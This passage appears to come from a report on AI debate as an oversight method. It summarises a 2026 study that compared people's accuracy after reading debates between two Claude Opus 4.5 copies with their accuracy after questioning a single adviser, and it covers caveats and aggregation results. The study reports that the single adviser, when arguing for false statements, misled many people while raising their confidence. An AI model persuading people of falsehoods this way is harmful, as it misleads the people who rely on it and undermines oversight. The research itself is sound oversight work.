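In a debate, two AI models answer each other's arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about a little-known development in science or technology. One pair was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them.

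Everyone first chose between the statements. Then 92 people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the statements, while another 80 questioned a single copy that argued for one side. Everyone then chose again.

| | Debate | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 38 → 53 of 92 (41% → 58%) | 41 → 39 of 80 (51% → 49%) |
| Wrong at first, then corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
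| Right at first, then misled | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The single adviser corrected a slightly larger share of the people who started out wrong than debate did. It also misled a similar share of those who started out right, so accuracy didn't improve, although confidence rose by 16 points. Debate's main advantage was that it misled far fewer people.

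As in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the debates have no false acceptance or false rejection rate. The adviser's results don't give these rates either, because they combine sessions in which it defended the true statement with sessions in which it defended the false one. But a choice between a true and a false statement measures only discrimination, so the improvement after debate was probably in discrimination.

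The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy after debate runs from about 47% to 67%, so people may still have been doing no better than chance. They had also started below 50%, which left more people to correct than to mislead. Of the 23 people who changed their minds, 19 moved to the right answer, compared with the 13 or 14 expected if they had changed at random.

The comparison with a single adviser has further weaknesses. Participants in the debate condition earned more on average (£16.93 an hour against £11.48), which may have affected their effort. The researchers wrote the statements from sources they considered reliable, but no domain experts checked the statements, so some of the gold labels could be wrong.

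Combining verdicts gave the highest accuracy in the study. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes, the majority verdict was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Giving more weight to confident people raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%. Discussion among participants did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

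Filtering by confidence also helped, but not enough to meet a strict bar. Among individual verdicts given after reading a debate, 61.3% were right. About 28% of the verdicts had a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75% of those were right. If acting on a wrong verdict were four times as bad as setting aside a right one, even this group would fall short of the 80% bar on average.
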